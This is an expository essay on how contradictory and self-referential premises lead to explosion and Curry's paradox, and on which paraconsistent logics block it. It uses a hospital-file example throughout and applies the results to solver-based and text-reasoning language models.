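# Controlling inference from contradictory and self-referential premises in language model reasoning

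## How contradictory or self-referential premises come to prove anything

In classical logic, the system that university courses almost always teach, contradictory premises prove every statement. Logicians call this principle explosion, or *ex falso quodlibet* ("from a falsehood, whatever you like"). Self-referential sentences can also seem to prove anything, even when no premises conflict. For example, "If this sentence is true, then the Moon is made of cheese" seems to prove that the Moon is made of cheese. These results don't affect mathematicians' daily work much, but they matter when somebody draws conclusions from unchecked material, such as a database with many contributors, a legal file, or a long document that a user gives to a language model. In such cases, controlling inference means keeping the conclusions that the material supports and blocking the rest.

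A hospital file of five statements is small enough to check by hand. Call them the ward premises:

- (1) Ana is on the ward list.
- (2) If Ana is on the ward list, she has been screened.
- (3) Ana has not been screened.
- (4) The pharmacy is open.
- (5) If the pharmacy is open, Ben gets his medicine.

Premises (1) and (2) together imply that Ana has been screened, which contradicts (3). The premises are therefore inconsistent, meaning that they cannot all be true together, even though no two of them contradict each other. A reader who skims the file could easily miss this. Premises (4) and (5) have nothing to do with Ana.

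Three questions test how a method handles the file: does Ben get his medicine, has Ana been screened, and is the Moon made of cheese? A good method answers yes to the question about Ben, because (4) and (5) settle it and nothing in the file contradicts them. It marks the question about Ana as disputed and concludes nothing about the Moon, since the file has no bearing on it. Classical logic fails by concluding too much. A method that discards the whole file when it finds a contradiction avoids conclusions about the Moon, but it also fails because it leaves the question about Ben unanswered.

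### What it means for a conclusion to follow

Logicians define entailment in two ways. On one definition, premises entail a conclusion when there is no case in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes validity, on this account, as the absence of such counterexamples. On the other, premises entail a conclusion when somebody can derive it from them in small steps that each follow a stated rule.

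Under the counterexample definition, the ward premises entail "the Moon is made of cheese" if no case makes the premises true and that conclusion false. Only two facts about Ana matter: whether she is on the list and whether she has been screened. If she is not on the list, (1) is false, whether or not she has been screened. If she is on the list and has been screened, (3) is false. If she is on the list and has not been screened, (2) is false. These cases cover every possibility, and none makes all three premises true. So none makes them true *and* the conclusion false, and the entailment holds whatever the Moon is made of.

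In classical logic, the derivation account agrees with the counterexample account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) presents a system of rules for "and", "or", "if", "not", "all" and "some" that is both sound and complete. It is sound because it derives a conclusion only where there is no counterexample, and complete because a derivation exists wherever there is no counterexample. Completeness guarantees that the rules lead from the ward premises to the conclusion about the Moon. A designer can choose different rules, but any set that is complete in this sense will allow the same derivation.

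Basu and Roy (2025), in *Generalized Explosion Principles*, point out that explosion has two separate explanations. One is that any conclusion can be derived from a contradiction, and the other is that no assignment of truth values makes both a statement and its negation true. The difference is easy to miss in a sound and complete logic, where the two explanations hold together. If the logic lacks either property, one explanation can hold without the other, so a designer who wants to block explosion has to know which one a given repair affects.

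A theory or set of premises is trivial if every statement follows from it, and inconsistent if it contains a contradiction. In classical logic every inconsistent theory is trivial, but people do not always reason that way. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom had electrons orbiting without radiating energy, while Maxwell's equations, which the theory also used, required them to radiate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives this as an example of a theory that was inconsistent but not trivial in use, because physicists did not infer just anything about electrons from it.

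### From the ward premises to the Moon

The best-known derivation of explosion needs three rules. Modus ponens goes from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Disjunction introduction goes from "A" to "A or B", for any B. Disjunctive syllogism goes from "A or B" and "not A" to "B".

- E1. Ana is on the ward list. (premise 1)
- E2. If Ana is on the ward list, she has been screened. (premise 2)
- E3. Ana has been screened. (E1 and E2, modus ponens)
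- E4. Ana has been screened or the Moon is made of cheese. (E3, disjunction introduction)
- E5. Ana has not been screened. (premise 3)
- E6. The Moon is made of cheese. (E4 and E5, disjunctive syllogism)

Each step looks harmless on its own. An "or" statement is true whenever one of its sides is, so E4 claims less than E3. Disjunctive syllogism is elimination, the reasoning people use to solve sudoku puzzles. The problem comes from combining the steps, because E3 is the only support for E4, and E5 removes that support. When the premises are consistent, ruling out one side of an "or" statement leaves the other side to make it true, but here nothing ever supported the other side.

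The argument is often named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis, who found it independently, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to William of Soissons in the twelfth century. By the late fifteenth century, a school of logicians at Cologne was resisting explosion by rejecting disjunctive syllogism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* likewise concludes from the derivation that anyone who rejects explosion must also reject disjunctive syllogism. This follows only if they keep disjunction introduction and the practice of chaining one step to the next. Most people would rather keep both, and giving up disjunctive syllogism has an obvious drawback.

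If we replace the claim about the Moon with "Ben does not get his medicine", E1 to E6 prove that instead, while (4) and (5) still prove that he does. So explosion does more than add absurd conclusions. It also makes the file's one good answer worthless, because the file can now prove the opposite too.

Could one simply delete disjunctive syllogism, then? Deleting it stops E6 and leaves open another route, which uses no "or" at all. It runs by reductio, the rule that lets a reasoner reject an assumption that leads to a contradiction:

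- R1. Ana has been screened. (premises 1 and 2, modus ponens)
- R2. Ana has not been screened. (premise 3)
- R3. Suppose that the Moon is not made of cheese. (assumption)
- R4. Under this assumption, Ana has been screened and has not been screened. (R1 and R2)
- R5. So it is not the case that the Moon is not made of cheese. (R3 to R4, reductio)
- R6. The Moon is made of cheese. (R5, cancelling the double negation)

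The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives explosion this way in its own system. The system's official rules include neither explosion nor disjunctive syllogism, but explosion still follows from rules adopted for other purposes.

Removing another rule, the cancelling of double negations, stops the derivation at R5, but a contradiction can still prove the denial of any statement without that rule. If we suppose that Ben gets his medicine, the contradiction about Ana is still there, so we can reject the supposition and conclude that he does not. Intuitionistic logic, a well-known rival of classical logic, drops the cancelling rule and is still explosive, meaning that a contradiction proves every statement.

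The reductio route seems wrong because it rejects the assumption in R3 over a contradiction that the assumption did nothing to produce. Ana's file was contradictory before anybody mentioned the Moon. A stricter rule would let a reasoner reject an assumption only if the contradiction depended on it. Some paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not entail every statement, start from a requirement like this.

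Explosion is defensible because contradictory premises are never all true, so it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Classical logic also needs it to ensure that a conclusion can be derived exactly when there is no counterexample. Dialetheists, a small minority of logicians, hold that some contradictions are true, so they dispute the claim that contradictory premises are never all true. A more common objection is that explosion lets premises prove conclusions they have nothing to do with. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Mark Colyvan's joke that nobody has claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, from the contradiction in naive set theory, although the rules would allow a one-line proof.

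The defence is sound, but it only reassures a reasoner whose premises are true. The hospital clerk has Ben waiting and a ward file with at least one wrong entry, and cannot tell which entry it is.

### A proof that starts from no contradiction

Suppose the hospital strikes out premise (3). The four remaining premises are consistent, and neither of the derivations above can reach the Moon any longer, since the first needs premise (3) at E5 and the second needs it at R2. Now somebody writes one more line at the foot of the page and labels it K:

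K: If K is true, then the Moon is made of cheese.

K is called a Curry sentence after the logician Haskell Curry, who published the first paradoxes of this kind, about properties, in 1942. Peter Geach and Martin Löb gave the version about truth in 1955. Löb credited it to the referee of his paper, whom historians have identified as Leon Henkin.

The derivation needs modus ponens again, plus two further resources. The truth rules go from a sentence to "that sentence is true" and back. Conditional proof goes from a derivation of B under the assumption A to the assertion "if A then B", at which point the assumption drops away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) sets out the argument in six lines, here with the Moon as the conclusion:

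- C1. Suppose that K is true. (assumption)
- C2. If K is true, then the Moon is made of cheese. (C1, truth rule, since this is what K says)
- C3. The Moon is made of cheese. (C1 and C2, modus ponens)
- C4. If K is true, then the Moon is made of cheese. (C1 to C3, conditional proof)
- C5. K is true. (C4, truth rule, since C4 is K itself)
- C6. The Moon is made of cheese. (C4 and C5, modus ponens)

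K is never a premise. Line C1 only supposes that K is true, and C4 discharges the supposition. The proof doesn't require anyone to believe or assert K, only that K can be written in the language and that the rules apply to it. Checking that every premise is true before accepting it therefore doesn't solve the problem.

The derivation also depends on an unstated rule, contraction, which lets an assumption that is used more than once count as a single assumption. Line C3 uses the assumption C1 twice, once directly and once through C2, which was derived from C1. Strictly speaking, then, lines C1 to C3 show that the Moon claim follows from "K is true" taken twice, and C4 needs contraction to treat the two uses as one. Without contraction, conditional proof would yield only "if K is true, then, if K is true, the Moon is made of cheese". That is a longer sentence than K, so C5 would not follow.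 People rarely notice contraction in ordinary reasoning, because a fact can be used any number of times, but some logics drop the rule to block derivations like this one.

The same argument would have worked with any other consequent. If the language contains a Curry sentence for every statement, then every statement has a proof, so the theory is trivial even though no premises conflicted.

### The liar sentence needs explosion and the Curry sentence does not

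Let N be the more famous liar sentence, "N is not true". K differs from N in a way that matters for any repair, although people often group the two together.

- L1. N is not true. (Suppose that N is true; then, by the truth rule, N is not true; so reject the supposition.)
- L2. N is true. (L1, truth rule, since L1 is what N says)
- L3. N is true and N is not true. (L1 and L2)

The derivation ends at L3, a contradiction about N. Deriving the claim about the Moon from L3 requires explosion, either through E4 to E6 or through R3 to R6. A reasoner that doesn't use explosion can accept L3 as an oddity about one strange sentence. Avoiding explosion doesn't block the Curry derivation, which reaches the claim about the Moon directly, without using "not" or passing through a contradiction.

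Arthur Prior noticed in 1955 that the two kinds of argument nevertheless have the same structure. In the liar case, a sentence leads to its own negation. Reductio turns that into an outright proof of the negation, the truth rule then gives the sentence itself, and explosion derives any conclusion from the contradiction. In the Curry case, a sentence A leads to "if A then B". Contraction turns that into an outright proof of "if A then B", the truth rule then gives A, and modus ponens derives B. Modus ponens therefore has the same role in the Curry argument as explosion has in the liar argument. Some logicians would gladly give up explosion, but far fewer would give up modus ponens.

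Geach had already noted that someone who adopts "a queer sort of negation" to keep the ordinary view of truth can avoid the liar paradox but not Curry's, which doesn't involve negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several prominent paraconsistent logics can contain a liar contradiction without becoming trivial, but a Curry sentence still makes them trivial. Conversely, restricting the truth rules while leaving the rest of classical logic alone blocks K but has no effect on the ward premises, which do not mention truth.

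### Solvers and models that reason in text

How much of this applies to a computer that reads the ward file depends on how it reasons, and two designs are in use.

Some systems translate ordinary language into formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that tries to decide whether formal statements can all be true together. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes one in which a language model turns the premises, reasoning steps and proposed conclusion into first-order formulas, and an automated theorem prover checks them. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) also combines language models with a solver, but samples several paths per question, which takes more computation.

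Such a system typically tests a conclusion by adding its denial to the premises and using the solver to check whether they can all be true together. With the ward premises in classical form, the answer is always no, because those premises cannot all be true even without the addition. The system would therefore report that Ben gets his medicine, that Ana has been screened and that the Moon is made of cheese. It would also report the denial of each if someone tested that instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of this problem in databases, where data-entry mistakes and merged sources introduce contradictions, and hidden contradictions can produce spurious answers. It adds that no general algorithm detects them all.

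The same kind of system handles contradictions differently when it uses a different logic. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025), a user types assertions in ordinary language and the system translates them into a paraconsistent logic. That logic, rather than the language model, lets the reasoner detect a conflict between two assertions, continue reasoning, and identify which conclusions are contested.

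A clumsy translation into formulas can introduce a contradiction that the text did not contain. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) includes a prompt for this situation, which informs the model that its previous translation led to an inconsistency and instructs it to reread the text and correct the translation. That makes sense if the text is consistent and the translation is wrong. The ward premises are inconsistent in plain English, so a faithful second translation would be inconsistent too, and the model could remove the inconsistency only by changing the premises.

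The other design has no solver. A language model reads the premises and writes out its reasoning in words. It need not apply disjunction introduction to Ana's screening, or apply it consistently from one day to the next, and no soundness theorem guarantees that its conclusions follow from its premises. Derivations like E1 to E6 therefore do not predict its answers, and it is not obvious that its answers should be judged against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several views of how formal logic relates to reasoning in ordinary language. One is that the formulas show the true structure of the reasoning. Another is that they are a mathematical model of it, as a set of point masses can model a physical object, and a model may leave things out. On this view, a language model that does not infer the conclusion about the cheese has not obviously made a mistake.

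Anyone who tests language models on contradictory premises has to decide which answers count as correct, and classical logic gives no usable standard. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a benchmark for open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), acknowledges this problem. In classical logic, its inconsistent premises entail every proposition in the test. The benchmark instead counts abstention (declining to give a definite answer) as correct. Its prompt offers three labels but does not tell the model to choose "Indeterminate" when the premises conflict, so a model may choose a wrong label only because it interpreted the instructions differently.

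The scoring rule is also too coarse for the three ward questions. It would rightly credit a model for abstaining about the Moon, but would also credit it for abstaining about Ben, whose medicine was never in doubt. How a text-reasoning model handles contradictory premises is an empirical question, and the answer will depend partly on whether the experiment includes questions like the one about Ben.

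## Logics in which a contradiction does not prove everything

A logic in which the hospital file does not entail the claim about the Moon has to break the derivation E1 to E6 somewhere. We assume for now that the file supports both E3, "Ana has been screened", and its denial, E5. Logicians have tried blocking the elimination step to E6, blocking the step to E4, which introduces the Moon, allowing each step on its own but not in sequence, and forbidding the use of E3 and E5 together. Each proposal also has to block the reductio derivation, R1 to R6.

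Blocking the Moon claim is easy if that is the only goal. Basu and Roy describe a logic in which premises entail only themselves. A contradiction proves nothing new in this logic, but nobody can conclude that Ben gets his medicine either, because that statement is not one of the five premises. Stanisław Jaśkowski published one of the earliest paraconsistent logics in 1948. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required that contradictions not prove everything, that the logic be rich enough for practical inference, and that it have an intuitive justification. Most of the difficulties described below come from the second condition.

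### Counting a statement as both true and false

The step to E6 is disjunctive syllogism, which assumes that a statement is not true if its negation is true. The Logic of Paradox (LP), which Florencio Asenjo proposed in the 1960s and Graham Priest found independently in 1979, drops this assumption. It adds a third value, "both", to "true" and "false", and logicians call a statement with this value a glut. First Degree Entailment, which J. Michael Dunn and Nuel Belnap developed in the 1970s, adds a fourth value, "neither", for a gap.

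The tables need no new ideas about "not", "and" and "or". As *Non-contingency in a paraconsistent setting* (2024) explains, Dunn and Belnap kept the classical conditions for truth and falsity but treated the two independently:

- "Not A" is true when A is false, and false when A is true.
- "A and B" is true when both parts are true, and false when at least one part is false.
- "A or B" is true when at least one part is true, and false when both parts are false.

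Working through the cases gives these tables, in which "true" and "false" mean true only and false only:

| A | not A |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| both | both |
| neither | neither |
| false | true |

| A and B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true | true | both | neither | false |
| A both | both | both | false | false |
| A neither | neither | false | neither | false |
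| A false | false | false | false | false |

| A or B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true | true | true | true | true |
| A both | true | both | true | both |
| A neither | true | true | neither | neither |
| A false | true | both | neither | false |

The odd-looking entries are those that combine "both" with "neither". If A is both true and false and B is neither, "A or B" is true because A is true, and it isn't false because B isn't false, so its value is "true only". Deleting every row and column for "neither" leaves the tables of LP.

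Using these values does not require believing that some contradictions are true. Belnap meant them to record whether a computer has been told that a statement is true, that it is false, both, or nothing. On this reading, giving "both" to "Ana has been screened" records that entries conflict, not that Ana both has and has not been screened. LP can be read the same way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

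A sentence is at least true if its value is "true" or "both". In both logics, premises entail a conclusion when every assignment of values that makes all the premises at least true also makes the conclusion at least true. If "Ana has been screened" has the value "both" and "the Moon is made of cheese" is false, then E3, E4 and E5 all have the value "both", so they are at least true, while E6 is false. This assignment is therefore a counterexample to both disjunctive syllogism and explosion.

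*Non-distributive relatives of ETL and NFL* (2024) discusses Exactly True Logic, a system by Pietz and Rivieccio that uses the same four values but requires entailment to preserve "true and not false" rather than "at least true". This makes disjunctive syllogism valid again, because if "not A" is exactly true then A is exactly false, and "A or B" can be exactly true only if B is. But it also makes explosion valid again, because A and "not A" can never both be exactly true, so there can be no counterexample.

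Logical truths are statements that hold without premises. LP has all the logical truths of classical logic, including "not both A and not A", as *Generating proof systems for three-valued propositional logics* (2024) notes. This is because changing every "both" to "true" in an LP assignment to simple statements gives a classical assignment. Any statement that is true under the classical assignment is "true" or "both" under the original one. The Belnap-Dunn logic has no logical truths in this vocabulary, because an assignment that gives "neither" to every simple statement also gives "neither" to every compound.

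This difference affects reductio. In both logics, the derivation about the Moon fails at R5, and the assignment just given is again the counterexample: Ana's two entries are at least true, while "it is not the case that the Moon is not made of cheese" is false. LP still keeps a limited form of the rule. If an assumption leads to a contradiction without other premises, its negation is a classical logical truth and therefore holds in LP. Even this limited form fails in the Belnap-Dunn logic, because "A and not A" leads to a contradiction, but if A is neither true nor false, so is the denial of "A and not A".

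### Refusing to add an unrelated alternative

Someone who thinks the trouble starts earlier, at E4, can argue that a statement about Ana's screening does not contain one about the Moon, because her screening has no bearing on the Moon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view of what "follows" means to the twelfth-century philosopher Abelard, who preferred to say that the sense of the premises contains the sense of the conclusion.

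R. B. Angell's logic of analytic containment is a modern version. *Directional Deduction* (2022) gives its characteristic pattern, in which "A and B" contains A, but A does not contain "A or B". The Belnap-Dunn logic treats "Ana has been screened" as equivalent to "Ana has been screened, and either she has been screened or the Moon is made of cheese". Angell's logic does not, because only the longer sentence mentions the Moon. Kit Fine and Thomas Ferguson have each supplied many-valued tables for the system, so a program can check containment in much the same way as it checks LP. *An Epimorphism between Fine and Ferguson's Matrices for Angell's AC* (2021) relates the two sets of tables.

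Angell's logic gives up disjunction introduction, but disjunctive syllogism still fails in it. His equivalences are a proper part of the Belnap-Dunn ones, so an inference that fails in Belnap-Dunn logic, such as the step to E6, also fails in his. The same is true of R5, because conflicting entries about Ana contain neither a claim about the Moon nor the denial of a claim about Ben.

A cruder approach would keep classical logic and reject any conclusion that mentions something the premises don't. That removes the Moon claim, but explosion can still prove "Ben does not get his medicine" because Ben is in the file. The opposite filter does no better. In the "left variable inclusion" logics that Basu and Roy discuss, a premise can support a conclusion only if the conclusion mentions everything the premise does. Ana's entries then cannot prove anything about the Moon, but premise (5) cannot prove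 anything about Ben alone either, because it also mentions the pharmacy.

The failure of disjunction introduction also does not guarantee that explosion fails. Dmitri Bochvar's three-valued logic, which *Containment logics* (2018) identifies as the "containment companion" of classical logic, has a value that amounts to "meaningless", and any compound with a meaningless part is itself meaningless. So "A or B" is meaningless when A is true and B is meaningless, which makes the step to E4 invalid. But entailment in this logic preserves only plain truth, and no assignment makes A and "not A" both plainly true, so they still entail the Moon claim even though the usual derivation fails. Basu and Roy warned about this gap between the two explanations of explosion.

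Disjunction introduction is also useful. Suppose the ward has a rule that anyone with a fever or a rash goes to a side room. A nurse who knows that Ben has a fever needs to infer "Ben has a fever or a rash" before she can apply the rule. Explosion is a serious drawback of keeping that step, but giving it up would block everyday inferences like hers.

### Accepting each step but not the chain

Neil Tennant's core logic, which he began to develop in the 1980s, keeps disjunction introduction and disjunctive syllogism as single steps. E3 proves E4, and E4 with E5 proves E6. Ordinarily, a principle called cut would combine these proofs into a proof of E6 from E3 and E5. Core logic has a weaker principle. If the combined premises of two proofs are inconsistent, the reasoner may get only a proof that the premises conflict, not a proof of the conclusion.

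Tennant claims that core logic agrees with intuitionistic logic about logical theorems, about which premises are inconsistent, and about what follows from consistent premises. If he is right, core logic handles the ward file well. Premises (4) and (5) are consistent and prove that Ben gets his medicine. Premises (1) and (2) prove that Ana has been screened, which contradicts (3), but no premises in the file prove the Moon claim.

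The reductio route fails for a related reason. Core logic has no "weakening", the rule that lets a reasoner add an unused premise, so the reasoner cannot reject the unused supposition from R3 at R5. Minimal logic, another subsystem of intuitionistic logic, does allow unused suppositions. It avoids explosion, but a contradiction still proves the negation of any statement.

In core logic, "not A" alone proves "if A then B" for any B, which looks alarming. Premise (3) therefore proves "if Ana has been screened, then the Moon is made of cheese", and (1) and (2) prove that she has been screened. Core logic also allows modus ponens, so only the ban on chaining prevents a proof that the Moon is made of cheese.

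A preprint of June 2026 builds an attack on this feature. Vidal-Rosset (2026), in *A Proof in Coq that Core Logic is not Paraconsistent*, uses Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically, on a fragment of core logic with five rules for "not" and "if". With the technical vocabulary stripped out, the argument runs like this:

- V1. In core logic, "not A" proves "if A then B".
- V2. So "not A", together with "if (if A then B), then B", proves B.
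- V3. In minimal logic, those two premises prove B only if A and "not A" already prove B.
- V4. If the same holds in core logic, then by V2 A and "not A" prove B, and core logic is explosive.

The "if" in V4 is essential because the final theorem in Coq has two named hypotheses. The first is Tennant's claim that A and "not A" do not prove an unrelated B. The second is that the principle in V3 carries over from minimal logic to core logic. The theorem proves that these hypotheses cannot both be true.

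The same Coq file then shows which of them is false. Tennant's claim holds in the five-rule fragment because, given only A and "not A", no rule there yields an unrelated simple statement B. The other hypothesis fails because the rule behind V1 is new to core logic, and a fact about which proofs exist in a smaller system may no longer hold once a rule is added. Vidal-Rosset accepts all this but replies that Tennant committed himself in print to the second hypothesis, partly by presenting the rejection of explosion as common ground with minimal logic. Without that hypothesis, he argues, the paraconsistency of core logic is "proclaimed rather than grounded".

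That complaint about Tennant's reasons for his claim may be fair, but it doesn't make explosion derivable. The proof in the Coq file shows that explosion fails in the fragment it covers, so the preprint's title is stronger than its theorem. The fragment has no "and" or "or", so the proof doesn't settle whether explosion fails in the full logic. In *The Core Logic Paradox*, Vidal-Rosset (2019) had already argued from the same tension: core logic rejects explosion as an inference but accepts "if not A, then if A then B" as a theorem.

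The preprint is more convincing about the drawback of restricting cut. If unrestricted cut is added to core logic, V1 brings explosion back, so the restriction has to stay. But people and programs save conclusions and build on them later. With core logic, they would have to record which premises each saved conclusion came from and check for a conflict before combining two conclusions.

### Keeping separate premises apart

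Jaśkowski's own approach starts from a discussion in which people disagree. Each participant is consistent, and a statement holds in the discussion if at least one participant accepts it. A conclusion follows from the premises if it holds in every discussion in which each premise holds.

In the hospital, the participants might be the staff who made the entries. One accepts E3 and must therefore accept E4, while another accepts E5. Nobody accepts both E4 and E5, so nobody has to accept E6. The reductio route stops at R4, which joins the two claims about Ana into one contradiction that no participant holds. In general, adjunction, the step from two separate premises A and B to "A and B", is invalid. Explosion remains valid for a single entry of the form "Ana has and has not been screened", because no consistent participant could accept it.

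Keeping premises apart also blocks inferences from premises that have no part in the contradiction. If the pharmacist accepts (4), a nurse accepts (5), and "if" has its classical meaning, nobody has to accept that Ben gets his medicine. Jaśkowski's solution was a special conditional, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy paraphrases as "if some participant states that *A*, then *B*". With (2) and (5) in this form, the right conclusions all follow from the file. Ben gets his medicine, "Ana has been screened" and its negation both hold in the discussion, and no participant has to say anything about the Moon. But the translator must read "if the pharmacy is open" as "if anyone says that the pharmacy is open", which is not what the hospital wrote and would let a single careless entry trigger the rule.

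### Marking statements as consistent

The Brazilian logician Newton da Costa held that explosion is harmless for well-behaved statements and that the logic should be able to express which statements those are. The logics of formal inconsistency, which grew out of his work, have an extra symbol for "A is consistent". In these logics, A and "not A" do not prove everything unless "A is consistent" is added as a premise. Da Costa's first system expressed consistency by the formula "not both A and not A", whereas Carnielli and Marcos's *A Taxonomy of C-systems* treats it as a primitive notion with its own axioms.

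E6 follows from E4 and E5 only if someone has also marked "Ana has been screened" as consistent, and rejecting the supposition about the Moon at R5 requires the same mark. Modus ponens needs no mark, since these systems keep the negation-free part of classical logic. So the unmarked ward file again gives the right answers: it follows that Ben gets his medicine, both claims about Ana follow, and the Moon claim does not. With enough marks, a reasoner can recover every classical inference.

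The logic cannot determine which entries to mark as consistent. If the clerk marks them all on the first day, a contradiction will again prove everything. If he marks none, he can't use disjunctive syllogism even for the pharmacy. Carnielli and Marcos give an example of how contradictions can help with this. If two people are asked whether Dick lives in Arizona and they agree, both may be wrong, but if they disagree, one of them must be. Likewise, a conflict in the file identifies entries that should not be marked consistent, but a lack of conflict doesn't prove that the others should be.

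### Ben's medicine in the Logic of Paradox

LP has no marks and no special conditional. Its usual "if A then B" just abbreviates "not A, or B", as in classical logic. Premise (2) becomes "Ana is not on the ward list, or she has been screened", and (5) becomes "the pharmacy is not open, or Ben gets his medicine". Here is an assignment for the whole file:

| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| Ana is on the ward list | true |
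| Ana has been screened | both |
| The pharmacy is open | both |
| Ben gets his medicine | false |
| The Moon is made of cheese | false |

All five premises are at least true. Premise (1) is true, (3) and (4) are each both true and false, and (2) is both because its second half is. Premise (5) is also both, because it is an "or" statement in which "The pharmacy is not open" is both and "Ben gets his medicine" is false. The claims about the Moon and about Ben are false, so neither follows from the premises.

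Entailment in LP quantifies over every assignment, including those with a glut about the pharmacy, even though nothing in the file suggests any conflict there. Modus ponens for this "if" is disjunctive syllogism in other words, so it fails too.

LP in this form also mishandles the question about Ana, though the error is easier to miss. Let "Ana is on the ward list" be both true and false, and let "Ana has been screened" be false. Under this assignment, premises (1), (2) and (3) are all at least true, so they do not entail that she has been screened, and the derivation of the Moon claim stops as early as E3. They do entail that she has not been screened, since (3) is a premise. A system that used LP in this form would answer "no" to the question about Ana without reporting a dispute, so it would pass the test about the Moon but fail the other two.

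LP does support a hedged conclusion about Ben, that he gets his medicine or the pharmacy is both open and not open. *LP=>* (2013) interprets the inference in general as "either *q*, or one of our premises is inconsistent". That may be good enough for a clerk who can go and look at the pharmacy, but a program that has to release the medicine needs some rule for discarding the second possibility.

### A conditional that permits modus ponens

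Adding modus ponens for LP's original "if" is enough to turn LP back into classical logic, as *Generating proof systems for three-valued propositional logics* points out, so the repair has to use a new conditional. *A survey of paraconsistent logics* (2011) presents one, "if A then B", that is true when A is false only and otherwise has the same value as B. Modus ponens is valid for it because if A and the conditional are both at least true, B must be at least true as well.

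Rewriting (2) and (5) with this conditional gives the right answer to all three questions. Premises (4) and (5) now entail that Ben gets his medicine. Premises (1) and (2) entail that Ana has been screened, and (3) contradicts this, so the claim that she has been screened can only have the value "both". The Moon claim can still be false, so the premises do not entail it.

The new conditional does not support modus tollens, the step from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". If "Ana has been screened" is both true and false, then (2) and (3) are at least true even when Ana is plainly on the ward list, so (2) and (3) alone do not establish that she is not on it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conditional of relevant logic, which requires a connection between A and B and has no simple truth table, permits both modus ponens and modus tollens. It also permits a restricted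 reductio, in which A is rejected if A itself implies a contradiction. R5 does not qualify, because nothing shows that the Moon's composition implies anything about Ana.

With modus tollens, premises (2) and (3) also prove that Ana is not on the list, which contradicts (1). Her place on the list is then disputed as well as her screening. That seems right, since any of the three entries in the ward file might be wrong.

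Conditionals that obey modus ponens have another drawback. The truth-table conditional above also permits conditional proof, so adding the truth rules and a Curry sentence makes the Moon claim provable again. LP's original conditional blocks that derivation because modus ponens fails for it.

### As few gluts as possible

Adding a new conditional does not restore disjunctive syllogism, which many people find too useful to give up. If a nurse knows that Ben's tablets are in the cupboard or the trolley, and finds that they are not in the cupboard, she concludes that they are in the trolley. A logic that does not allow this inference seems to fail Jaśkowski's condition about practical inference, however well it handles contradictions.

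The usual reply is that the rule goes wrong only where there is a glut, so a reasoner may use it by default and withdraw it when a contradiction appears. Priest (1991), in *Minimally inconsistent LP*, turned this into a definition of entailment that considers only the assignments that make the premises at least true with as few gluts as possible. Assignments are compared by where their gluts occur rather than by how many there are. *Sequent-Type Calculi for Systems of Nonmonotonic Paraconsistent Logics* (2020) gives the exact condition: an assignment qualifies if no other assignment that satisfies the premises has gluts at only some of the same simple statements and nowhere else.

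For the ward premises, even with the old "if", two patterns of gluts qualify. The only sentence that is both true and false is either "Ana has been screened" or "Ana is on the ward list". The premises don't require a glut about the pharmacy, so neither pattern includes one. This rules out the countermodel about Ben, and it follows that he gets his medicine. The Moon claim can still be false, so it doesn't follow. When the premises are consistent, no gluts are needed and the logic agrees entirely with classical logic. Priest also proved that the stronger logic makes a theory trivial only if plain LP does, so the extra inferences never cause explosion by themselves.

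This approach still handles the question about Ana poorly. In the pattern where her place on the list is the glut, the statement that she has been screened is simply false, so the file still entails only the negative answer. It also entails that one of the two statements about her is a glut. Adding the modus ponens conditional would make the statement about her screening the glut, and would restore modus tollens by default in consistent files.

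Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, apply the same idea as a proof proceeds. Suppose the file also contains the entry "Ana has been screened or her visit is cancelled". Someone concludes from (3), by elimination, that the visit is cancelled. Later she notices that (1) and (2) imply that Ana has been screened. The elimination assumed that there was no contradiction about the screening, so she has to withdraw her conclusion, even though no entry has been added.

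In *Why Priest's reassurance is not reassuring*, Jc Beall (2012) objects that default reasoning of this kind can go wrong even if it never explodes. Beall considers a premise of the form "(A and not A) or B". Any assignment that makes this premise true without gluts also makes B true, so B follows in Priest's stronger logic. But if A really is a glut, the premise is true whatever B is, so the logic can lead from a true premise to an untrue and even absurd conclusion. Beall also considers restricting the logic to theories that contain at least one half of every "or" statement in them. Since LP accepts "A or not A" for every A, such a theory would already contain A or its negation for each A, so there would be nothing left to infer.

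How much this matters depends on what gluts are. The objection has force for Priest, a dialetheist, because he thinks the first half of such a premise is sometimes true. A clerk who attributes every contradiction to a typing error can accept the inference, because if the premise is true and contradictions never are, B is true. The clerk would be wrong to accept it only if the premise were a report of what the file contains, with "A and not A" meaning that the entries conflict.

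He does have to accept that a new entry can remove an earlier conclusion. Suppose a night porter adds a sixth entry, "the pharmacy is not open". With the old "if" and as few gluts as possible, "the pharmacy is open" must now be a glut, and the conclusion about Ben's medicine no longer follows. With the modus ponens conditional, (4) and (5) still prove that Ben gets it and nothing proves that he doesn't, so the system would report an undisputed "yes" that rests on a disputed entry. A hospital would probably prefer to lose the conclusion and send someone to check whether the pharmacy is open. To do that reliably, a program has to compare the whole file each time someone adds an entry, not just the two premises that support an answer.

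## Keeping classical logic and limiting which premises are used together

The logics described so far change what follows from the ward premises. Someone who prefers classical logic can keep it and still not conclude that the Moon is made of cheese, because "B follows from your beliefs" does not mean "you should now believe B". In his 1986 book *Change in View*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman distinguished implication, which is a relation between statements, from inference, which is a change in what somebody believes. A person who notices that her beliefs imply something absurd can either accept it or give up one of those beliefs, and usually she should give one up. If the clerk learns that premises (1) to (3) imply the claim about the Moon, the clerk should recheck Ana's entries.

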